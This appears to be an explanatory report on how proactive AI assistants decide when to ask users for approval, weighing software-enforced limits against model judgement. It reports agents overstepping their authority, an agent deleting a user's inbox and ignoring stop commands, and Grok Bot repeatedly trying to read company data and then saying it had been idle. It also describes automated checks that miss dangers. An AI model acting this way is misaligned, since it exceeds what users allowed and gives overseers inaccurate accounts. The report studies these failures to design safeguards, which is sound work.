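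The most informative scenarios come in 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the assistant to clean up a downloads folder, and the assistant proposes moving a file to the trash in one version and permanently deleting it in the other. A model that accounts for this difference should act less often when the deletion would be permanent.

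Agreement with the students was a poor sign of good judgement. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that asks for a fact if certain phrases suggest one is missing, asks for permission if a risky-sounding word appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded as expected in between 46% and 71% of pairs. The rule's score shows that a system can score well without detecting what makes an action risky. It doesn't show that keywords would work elsewhere, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

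| Change within the pair | Effect on how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| The user asked for something narrower | −78 to −100 |
| The user could not undo the action | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 |
| Other people would see the result | +2 to −17 |

Whether other people would see an action hardly changed what the models did, although this may be much of the reason the students were upset when their agent wrote to a professor. A model that gives visibility so little weight is poor at judging which messages its user would want to see before it sends them.

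The other ranges are rough because each feature appears in only three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the measured effect of higher stakes falls from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The models were strictest when the user hadn't requested the action. For example, if the user asked only for a list of calendar conflicts, the models almost never chose to move a meeting. In 8 of the 12 such cases, most of the students would have let the assistant go ahead. Judging by these choices, the models respect the limits of an instruction better than people do. That is hard to reconcile with AuthorizationBench, where agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs.

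Part of the explanation may be that models behave differently when they have to do the task themselves. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and an option to ask the user. Every model asked less often than when it had judged the same scenarios. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

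The experiment doesn't show why. When judging, a model sees the proposed action and a menu that includes asking for permission. When acting, it has to come up with the action itself, and its instructions don't mention permission. The menu may remind it that asking is possible. If so, a heartbeat that tells the model to deal with whatever needs attention is likely to produce too few questions. Developers also can't use an assistant's answers about described situations to predict how often it will check with its user. Even switching between equivalent versions of the same question changed how often a single model chose to act by 4 to 52.5 points.

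Clear rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled the answer, the three models that Pochampally tested were right 97% to 100% of the time, and their six mistakes under the plainly worded policies were all questions they didn't need to ask. A user who tells the assistant "show me any message to my boss before you send it" can therefore expect better results than one who tells it to use good judgement. But Pochampally wrote these cases so that the policy would settle them, and most users' rules will leave gaps.

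The students are also a weak standard, because there were only three of them, all had technical training, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The scenarios are artificial, so the benchmark can't show how often these decisions come up in real use or what ordinary users would want. The evidence that models ask less when acting doesn't depend on the students' opinions, since it compares each model with itself.

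### Why asking every time doesn't work

If models are bad at deciding when to ask, developers could make them ask before every action. The students who used OpenClaw would probably have welcomed at least some of these questions, since they rated "prefer to approve important actions" 4.60 out of 5 on average. But people who say they want to check everything may not do so once the model starts asking.

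The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

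Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

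The testers knew they were in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own files. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss many.

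Suppose an assistant asks its user to approve 30 actions a day, and the user would reject one in 500 if they thought about it. That makes about 22 bad requests a year. A user who catches 17% of them stops four, and one who catches 5% stops one. The other 18 to 21 go ahead with the user's approval, and afterwards it will look as if the user wanted them.

Constant questions also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Robb did something similar when he chose "Allow Always" for his keyboard sale. An assistant that asks about trivial things can therefore end up with more freedom than one that asks only about important ones.

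Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. They may have been disagreeing with the approach more than spotting danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. A plan gives the user something to think about and replaces a series of small requests. For the cancelled flight, the assistant could propose in one message to move the user to the 16:10 at no extra cost and email the new arrival time to the two people at the other company. The user could then object to the email without losing the seat.

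Another way to reduce the number of questions is to remember the answers. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December, dots have become less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given, which suggests that earlier versions asked again too often. But it is hard to decide what an earlier answer covers. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through and found that the check had usually identified the danger but had treated something the user said earlier as consent. A programmer who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

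An earlier approval is a good reason not to ask again if the new action is of the same kind, affects the same people, costs no more and takes place in similar circumstances. A user who approved one text to their sister about dinner has probably approved the next one about dinner, but not a text to her about their father's test results.

### A budget for questions

An interruption budget caps how many optional questions an assistant may ask its user in one task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such budgets in October 2026 in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. The budgets didn't count questions that the service's rules required, such as identity checks and compulsory confirmations.

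They also measured how much attention the questions took, since an easy question and a pointless one shouldn't count the same. A language model scored each question from 0 to 20 for how easy it was to read (r) and from 0 to 10 for how much it was worth asking (v). A question gets a high value only if the answer is necessary for the task, isn't already in the conversation, can't be found with the assistant's tools, and is something the user can supply. The attention cost of a session is the sum, over all its questions, of

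1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Each question therefore uses between 1 and 3 units of attention. Suppose the assistant asks, "The airline cancelled your 15:00 flight. Shall I switch you to the 16:10 at no charge?" With r at 18 and v at 9, this uses 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. The assistant then sends three paragraphs asking whether the user still has a meeting that is plainly in the calendar. With r at 10 and v at 1, that uses 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 units. The total is 3.6 units, and the second question uses twice as much attention as the first.

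To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score accounted for almost all of this agreement. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance, so a needless question seems to annoy people more than a long one.

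The main test used eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of task reward kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

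The third column overstates how well budgets work, because the models got much of the reward without asking anything. The last column counts only the reward that questions added, and a budget of one question cut that in half. A budget of three seems a better tradeoff, because the questions it prevented had added only about 1.8 points of reward (on a scale of 0 to 100) per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions.

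Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, so software has to enforce the cap on questions. The right cap also depends on the model, and should be lower for one that wastes most of its questions. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

A budget limits how many questions the assistant asks but doesn't help it choose the right ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore had each model review its questions against a record of everything the user had said. This cut the attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward, and removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Reviewing questions without that record made the results worse. In the shopping tasks, the models sometimes treated an option on a product page as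 the user's choice, as if the user wanted a blue jacket because the shop sold one.

The users were simulated and always replied. The results were less favourable for research tasks, where each user held between 2 and 20 clues and revealed one per question. For these tasks, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points. A task that depends on a lot of information from the user needs a larger question budget.

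Proactive assistants also raise two problems that the study didn't test. The formula gives a question the same penalty at 02:40 as at noon, so it needs a separate penalty for the time of day. The cap also applies to each task separately, so an assistant with ten background jobs could ask 30 questions in a day without exceeding its limit of three per task. It also needs a daily limit, and it should save questions that can wait and ask them together.

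An assistant also has to know what to do once its question budget runs out. In the study, it carried on without asking. That is reasonable when it lacks a fact and can make a harmless guess. When it lacks permission, it must not take the action, or it could do anything without approval after the third question. Actions like spending money or writing to strangers should always require approval, and requests for that approval should not count towards the budget.

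### Learning what one user wants

Over time, an assistant might learn when a particular user wants to be asked, and so ask fewer questions. This is harder than remembering a favourite airline, because people seldom state such preferences. They are more likely to reveal them by complaining about a reminder or letting a shortcut go without comment. These preferences also vary with the setting. Someone may let an assistant act freely at work but want to approve every message to their family.

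Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a benchmark called MemPABench to test whether an assistant can keep track of a user's preferences as they change. Its four simulated users are based on television characters, with their names and workplaces changed. Each user has settings for 14 preferences at work and in private life, such as how much the assistant does on its own and how often it makes contact unprompted. The assistant deals with each user in 99 sessions over four simulated months, during which five of the settings change. It then has to choose the right setting in new situations.

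Four models with no memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. A simpler system, which keeps a running file of notes and shows the model all of it, reached 59.2%. Models that received the correct preference directly chose correctly almost every time.

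The search-based systems failed mainly because they retrieve passages that resemble the current message, which tends to bring back what earlier tasks were about rather than how the user felt about the assistant's behaviour. Only 7 of 334 sampled searches produced a preference that applied. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work. All the systems had stored the objection, but one of the search-based systems retrieved the reminder without the objection, and all three led the assistant to choose frequent contact. The problem could be worse for a proactive assistant, because a heartbeat is the same generic message every time and gives the search very little to match.

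With the file of notes, the assistant had the opposite problem and applied preferences too widely. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, it got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% with no memory. In one case, a user asked in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The notes recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else. The file did help when preferences changed over time, although the assistant still chose correctly both before and after a change in only 25.4% of cases, up from 11.2% with no memory.

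Remembered preferences should therefore be labelled with where they apply, and the user should be able to read and correct them. The models did so well when given the preference directly that asking the user for a few important rules at the start is probably better than waiting for the assistant to infer them. Even that isn't always enough, because models that knew a user wanted to go through the details step by step still tended to ask too little and fill the gaps with assumptions.

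Results from real people are more encouraging, though less detailed. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people, then used simple feedback from each real user to adapt its timing, independence and style. The 34 participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. But the participants were responding to scenarios, so a badly timed message didn't actually wake or embarrass them.

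If users approve 97% of requests, partly out of habit, an assistant that treats each approval as a considered choice will wrongly conclude that it hardly ever needs to ask. Refusals and corrections are much better evidence, because people rarely rewrite an email out of habit. After a single refusal, the assistant should ask more often about similar actions. Before it starts asking less often, it should propose a specific rule, such as "You've approved the last ten changes to your gym bookings. Shall I make these without asking from now on?" This adds one more question, but the user knows what they are agreeing to and can take it back later.

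## Limits outside the model and judgement inside it

Once a user has agreed to a rule about gym bookings, developers can apply it in two ways. They can put the rule in the harness, which then refuses any action that breaks it. This is an enforced limit, and it holds regardless of the model's output. They can also rely on the model's judgement, which they shape through training and describe in published guidelines. For example, developers could enforce a ban on calls after 22:00 with a few lines of code that check the clock before dialling, or they could rely on the model's tendency to take the late hour into account and not call.

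Typing "don't call me after ten" usually only adds a sentence to the text the model reads, though the user may think they have set an enforced limit.

### An instruction the agent lost

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. In February 2026, her OpenClaw agent started deleting her email, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. She had to run to her computer to stop it. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she lost her entire inbox, while other coverage put the loss at about 200 emails.

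The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses compact a conversation that nears the limit by replacing older messages with a summary. Claude's chat app has done this since November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A summary of thousands of emails can easily omit one sentence about checking first, and the model then continues the job without that instruction.

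This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it would explain why the trouble began only with the larger inbox. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agent also ignored her when she told it to stop, which the diagnosis doesn't explain. Those messages were new, so compaction is unlikely to have removed them. The harness may not have passed them to the model until the current run had finished. A stop command should therefore go to the harness, which can end the run and cut off access to the mail without waiting for the model to respond.

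An instruction that stays in the context is still weaker than an enforced limit. Models follow clearly worded rules almost perfectly in short tests, but a long job gives them many chances to break one. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Likewise, an agent that asks before 99.9% of deletions has only about a 37% chance of asking before all of 1,000 deletions. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster. A harness that holds every deletion for approval doesn't rely on the agent to ask, however long the job runs.

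Lambert drew the same conclusion from the Yue case and others, and put the confirmation step for a home-made assistant in the harness. Lambert objects to relying on a prompt because the same model then has to do the work and check it.

### An instruction that never arrived

In Grok Bot, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, the user's refusal seems never to have reached the relevant part of the system. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes two bots on employees' accounts that made 31 unrequested attempts in five days to read work calendars, email and other services.

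One of the employees gave the bot several tasks one afternoon and approved each access by phone. The bot also offered four times to set up a recurring task, such as a morning summary, and the employee declined each time. It replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. The conversation ended at 16:14. BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* reports that the bot tried to read the employee's calendar at 07:46 the next day and made 12 such requests that morning. When asked about the requests that afternoon, the bot said it had been idle.

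SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* explains why the bot kept checking in after an employee repeatedly refused. The employee had refused the recurring tasks that the bot proposed in the chat. But the requests came from a separate feature, "proactive check-ins", which xAI's servers started automatically and which nothing said in the chat switched off. The check-ins left no trace in the history available to the model, so its false denial was probably not a lie.

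Some coverage claims more than the evidence supports. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* says the employee told the bot four times not to act independently, and that some requests came at night while employees slept. NewCore instead says that the employee declined offers and that a laptop was asleep. All the times BuzzArena lists fall between 07:42 and 19:54.

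NewCore also has a commercial reason to make the requests sound alarming, because it sells the gateway that caught them, which sits between AI agents and a company's accounts. It calls the requests unauthorised, but it had connected the bots to the company's tools itself, and xAI's support team described the check-ins as part of the product. The main finding doesn't depend on NewCore's wording, though. By NewCore's account, xAI confirmed that the feature existed and that nobody could turn it off, and xAI then added a switch.

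NewCore contacted xAI on 4 November, and the switch appeared on 12 November. The switch lets a company's administrator disable the check-ins, but they remain on by default, so an employee who wants them off has to know about the setting and persuade an administrator to change it.

None of the 31 requests reached any data, because the gateway rejects any request the account's owner doesn't approve within three minutes. All of them were attempts to read, although the same connections would also have let the bot send email and change calendar events, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*. The gateway applies this rule regardless of the bot's purpose, so it would also have rejected requests for a useful morning briefing if the owner hadn't approved them in time.

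### What dots, Muse and Duet enforce

OpenAI's dots also read a user's accounts without being asked, but OpenAI documents and limits this. During "proactive research", a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes. Its research tools can't message other people, change anything in a connected app, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal quotes these limits from OpenAI's help pages and adds that neither the dot nor the user can override them.

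The ban would stop a dot from selling a keyboard or cancelling a stranger's gym class because of something it found overnight, at least until it passed the checks that govern its other actions. It wouldn't have prevented anything Grok Bot attempted, since all of those requests were to read. It also doesn't protect the user's sleep, because it covers messages to other people and a dot can still send updates to its own user. Reading can also have later effects, because a dot keeps what it has saved from an app after the user disconnects the app, and at launch users couldn't inspect individual memories.

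Scheduled tasks and work that the user assigns follow different rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones* describes Auto-review, a system that examines certain actions before the dot takes them. Some of these actions need the user's confirmation. Users must do others themselves, including changing a password and moving money between financial accounts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can also pause a dot at any time.

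Users can adjust how freely a dot acts through Custom Rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests several, including "A budget is a spending limit, not authorization to buy something." Some rules written in ordinary language are easier for software to enforce than others. Code can recognise an attempt to send an email and hold the message until the user has seen it. A rule against making commitments on the user's behalf is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether "Tuesday should be fine" is a commitment.

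Anthropic opened a research preview of its proactive assistant, Claude Duet, on 21 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet asks for approval before it makes payments, deletes information or sends messages that may be sensitive. The request shows the action, the recipients and the content, as the students in the OpenClaw study wanted for their emails. It also appears outside the model, so a web page that Duet reads can't be used to answer it. Payments and new accounts need approval every time. Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if the user approves. Background routines follow the same rules, whereas a dot follows stricter rules for its proactive research.

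Meta's Muse has similar checks on purchases and other actions, but it let Matt Robb give a standing permission for messages. The software then enforced a wider limit than he had realised.

Some of these checks fall between an enforced limit and the model's own judgement. In Duet, a separate automated check, rather than the model doing the task, judges whether each action matches what the user intended. Another check looks for private information in outgoing messages. It might have helped the technology executive who, Cybernews reports, found that Grok Bot had posted his bank details in a company Slack channel. Anthropic acknowledges that this check can miss sensitive information and block harmless messages. Separate checks are useful, especially when text has misled the first model, but they can also be wrong.

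The limits these companies describe mostly protect money, accounts and private information, and place fewer restrictions on timing. Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, and users can choose how often it messages them and about what, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Within those settings, the model decides what is worth a message. Anthropic says it is still testing this judgement and has acknowledged that Duet can misjudge urgency (Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*).

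### What the developers' guidelines ask for

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within the scope of what its users have requested and authorised. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the wait, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. But it asks for special caution before a destructive action, because that is when pausing is most likely to be worth the time.

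OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Since September 2025, it has required an assistant that works autonomously to have an agreed scope. The scope covers which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including spending), and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid significant effects the instructions don't call for, and to confirm with the user when they seem unavoidable. It wants the assistant's changes to be reversible too, for example by having it back up a file before editing it.

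By that standard, many heartbeats lack a proper scope. The instruction "Check whether anything needs doing" includes no subgoals, no acceptable side effects and no point at which to pause. A better instruction might let the assistant read mail and the calendar, prepare drafts, and contact the user only about changes to that day's plans.

Both documents prescribe roughly the right behaviour, but they can't guarantee it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after these passages, and in the AuthorizationBench tests each exceeded its authority in more than one run in eight. Even a much lower rate would be too high for actions that the user can't undo.

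### The case for fixed rules

The argument for enforcing limits in software goes roughly like this:

1. A model will sometimes misjudge a situation, and nobody can reliably predict when.
2. Some misjudgements do serious harm that nobody can undo.
3. Software can block a given kind of action every time, whatever the model concludes.
4. So software should block the kinds of action that could do such harm.

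The evidence for the first two premises is strong, and the third is true of actions that code can recognise. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because blocking an action can also do serious harm. Suppose a user lets the assistant ring at night only for smoke alarms and early flights. At 03:00, their 16-year-old daughter texts that she has missed the last train, is alone at the station and has 4% battery left. The assistant can see the text, but the phone is on silent. Almost any parent would want the assistant to ring, and the rule forbids it. The user could add an exception for messages from their daughter, but nobody can list every such case in advance, and the next one might involve a neighbour or a babysitter.

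### The case for judgement

The opposing argument begins with that difficulty:

1. Whether an action is right depends on details that no list of rules can fully anticipate.
2. A capable model can take those details into account.
3. So the model should decide each case.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Tag, which lets teams use Claude in Slack, gives this some support. In the first version, a small classifier decided when Claude should speak up unprompted, looking at each new message by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* explains that Claude now makes this decision itself, using the rest of the channel, its memory and any standing instructions. Anthropic says this made it about 30% better at judging when to respond. That is the company's own figure, and a bad guess in a work chat does little harm, but it makes sense that a filter with no context would perform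 worse.

The weak point is the second premise. Suppose a fraudster sends the 03:00 text from an unknown number, claiming that the daughter has borrowed a phone and needs $300 sent to a new account for a taxi. The text gives her name and the right station, both of which the fraudster found online. A model that can be persuaded by good reasons can also be deceived by false ones. If it can send money on its own judgement, it may do so here, and a more compassionate model might do so sooner. A rule requiring the user's approval for every payment to a new recipient would stop the transfer. If the text were genuine, the rule would delay the money by only the few minutes it takes to wake the daughter's parent, provided the assistant is allowed to ring.

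### Choosing between them

In the first example, the rule blocked a phone call, and a mistaken call does limited harm. In the second, the assistant used its judgement and released money that the user might never recover. The same assistant can therefore have discretion over calls but not over payments.

A simple calculation helps to decide which actions need a rule. Suppose that a model wrongly takes some kind of action in a fraction q of the cases where it wants to. Each mistake does harm H, and each correct action brings a benefit B compared with stopping to ask. A rule that always makes the assistant ask is better when

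q × H > (1 − q) × B

which is the same as q > B / (B + H). If permanently deleting the wrong email does 60 points of harm and a saved question is worth 1, the rule is better once the model is wrong more than 1/61 of the time, or about 1.6%. For archiving, where a mistake does 3 points of harm, the model can be wrong up to 25% of the time before the rule is worth having. Developers need only an average error rate for this, which is much easier to measure than a reliable probability for each email. The calculation assumes that users read the requests. With dozens a day they mostly won't, so only a few kinds of action should have such a rule.

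Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution. It generally prefers judgement to firm rules, but sees a stronger case for rules where errors would be severe, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

The facts a rule depends on also have to come from somewhere other than the model it restrains. If the harness lets a call through at night whenever the model marks it urgent, the model still decides whether to call. The harness should instead check the clock, the user's settings and the airline's own records.

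An assistant can safely use its judgement to be more cautious than its rules require. For example, an assistant with permission to ring until 21:00 might decide not to ring at 20:30 because the calendar shows that the user has just come home from a funeral. It shouldn't be able to use its judgement to widen its permissions.

### One sequence of checks

These checks can run in order before each action. If an action fails a check, the assistant doesn't take it but may try something milder, such as drafting an email when it can't send one.

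| Check | What it has to establish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user has authorised this kind of action, and no later instruction withdraws it | Code for listed actions; the model for whether the request still fits |
| Third parties | Anyone else affected has invited the contact or would have no good reason to object | Mostly the model; code caps contacts per person |
| Reversibility | The user can undo the action, or has approved it | Code for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders |
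| Urgency | Waiting until the next good moment would do serious harm | The model, using deadlines it has looked up |
| Hour | The recipient's local time is acceptable, or a named exception applies | Code |
| Channel | This is the quietest channel that will reach the person in time | The model, up to the loudest channel the user allows |
| Retry cap | The assistant has attempts left for this person | Code |
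| Log | The record shows what the assistant did, tried and held back | Code |

Authority comes first because a large benefit can't make up for a lack of it, except in the rare emergencies described earlier. The log comes last but covers every step, including blocked actions and background reading. The harness has to write it. Grok Bot's own chat history showed none of its background requests, which were discovered only through the gateway's notifications and log.

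In the cancelled flight example, suppose the user lets the assistant contact them, read their mail, look up flights and hold one seat free of charge. The assistant needs the user's approval each time it buys a ticket or writes to anyone else. It may call only between 08:00 and 21:00, unless the airline cancels a flight due to leave before 09:00.

### The 06:30 departure

The airline's email saying the user's flight is cancelled arrives at 02:40. The email could be forged, so the assistant checks the booking in the airline's own system, which confirms the cancellation. It has authority to search for alternatives, and finds that the only flight that will get the user to the meeting leaves at 05:15 from an airport an hour away. It holds a seat. Holding a seat slightly affects other passengers, so the harness allows only one hold, which lapses automatically if the user doesn't want it.

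Buying the ticket fails the reversibility check, so code blocks the purchase until the user approves it. The email to the two people at the other company also needs approval, and their local time is another reason not to send it yet.

The assistant now has to judge urgency. To catch the 05:15, the user must leave by about 03:30, but the alarm is set for 04:00, and only a ringing phone is likely to wake them in time. With the earlier figures, a call is worthwhile if the probability that the user wants it is above 0.17, and the assistant estimates it at 0.5. Code then checks the hour. It is the middle of the night, but the exception applies because the cancelled flight was due to leave before 09:00.

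The assistant calls at 02:45 to say that the 06:30 flight is cancelled and ask one question, whether to buy a seat on the 05:15 from the other airport at a stated price. If nobody answers, it calls once more at 02:55. The ten-minute gap makes the phone unlikely to let the second call through as an urgent redial. The cap then prevents further calls. The assistant doesn't contact a relative, because a sleeping user's silence is no sign of danger. At 03:30 it releases the seat, finds the next best flight and leaves a message for 04:00.

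The exception permits a call but doesn't require one. If the best replacement were the half-empty noon flight from the earlier example, the assistant should let the user sleep, even though the code would allow it to call.

### The 15:00 departure

As before, the assistant confirms the cancellation, finds a seat on the 16:10 and holds it. The user's alarm is set for 07:00, which leaves plenty of time to decide. The threshold for a call is 0.67 and the assistant's estimate is still 0.5, so it decides to wait. Even if the model had overestimated the urgency of the meeting and tried to call, code would have blocked the call and let the user sleep, because the flight wasn't due to leave before 09:00.

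The assistant leaves a silent notification with the new flight, the price and a draft email to the other company. The user approves both over breakfast, and the email goes out at 08:00 the recipients' time. The log records that the assistant considered a call at 02:43 but didn't make it.

The rule gives the wrong answer if the facts change slightly. Suppose a strike has grounded every flight that afternoon, and the only way to reach the meeting is a train at 06:10. The user would have to leave home at 05:30, well before the alarm. The assistant can see this and would judge it right to ring at about 05:00, but the harness blocks it because the exception depends on the cancelled flight's scheduled departure time.

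The user could rewrite the exception to cover any journey they would have to start before their alarm. Code can check the train's departure time against the alarm, but the model has to judge whether the train is the last option and whether the meeting matters enough to wake the user. Some users will accept a few mistaken calls to get that flexibility, and others would rather miss the occasional meeting. Until the user has chosen, the assistant should leave the note and suggest the new exception in the morning.
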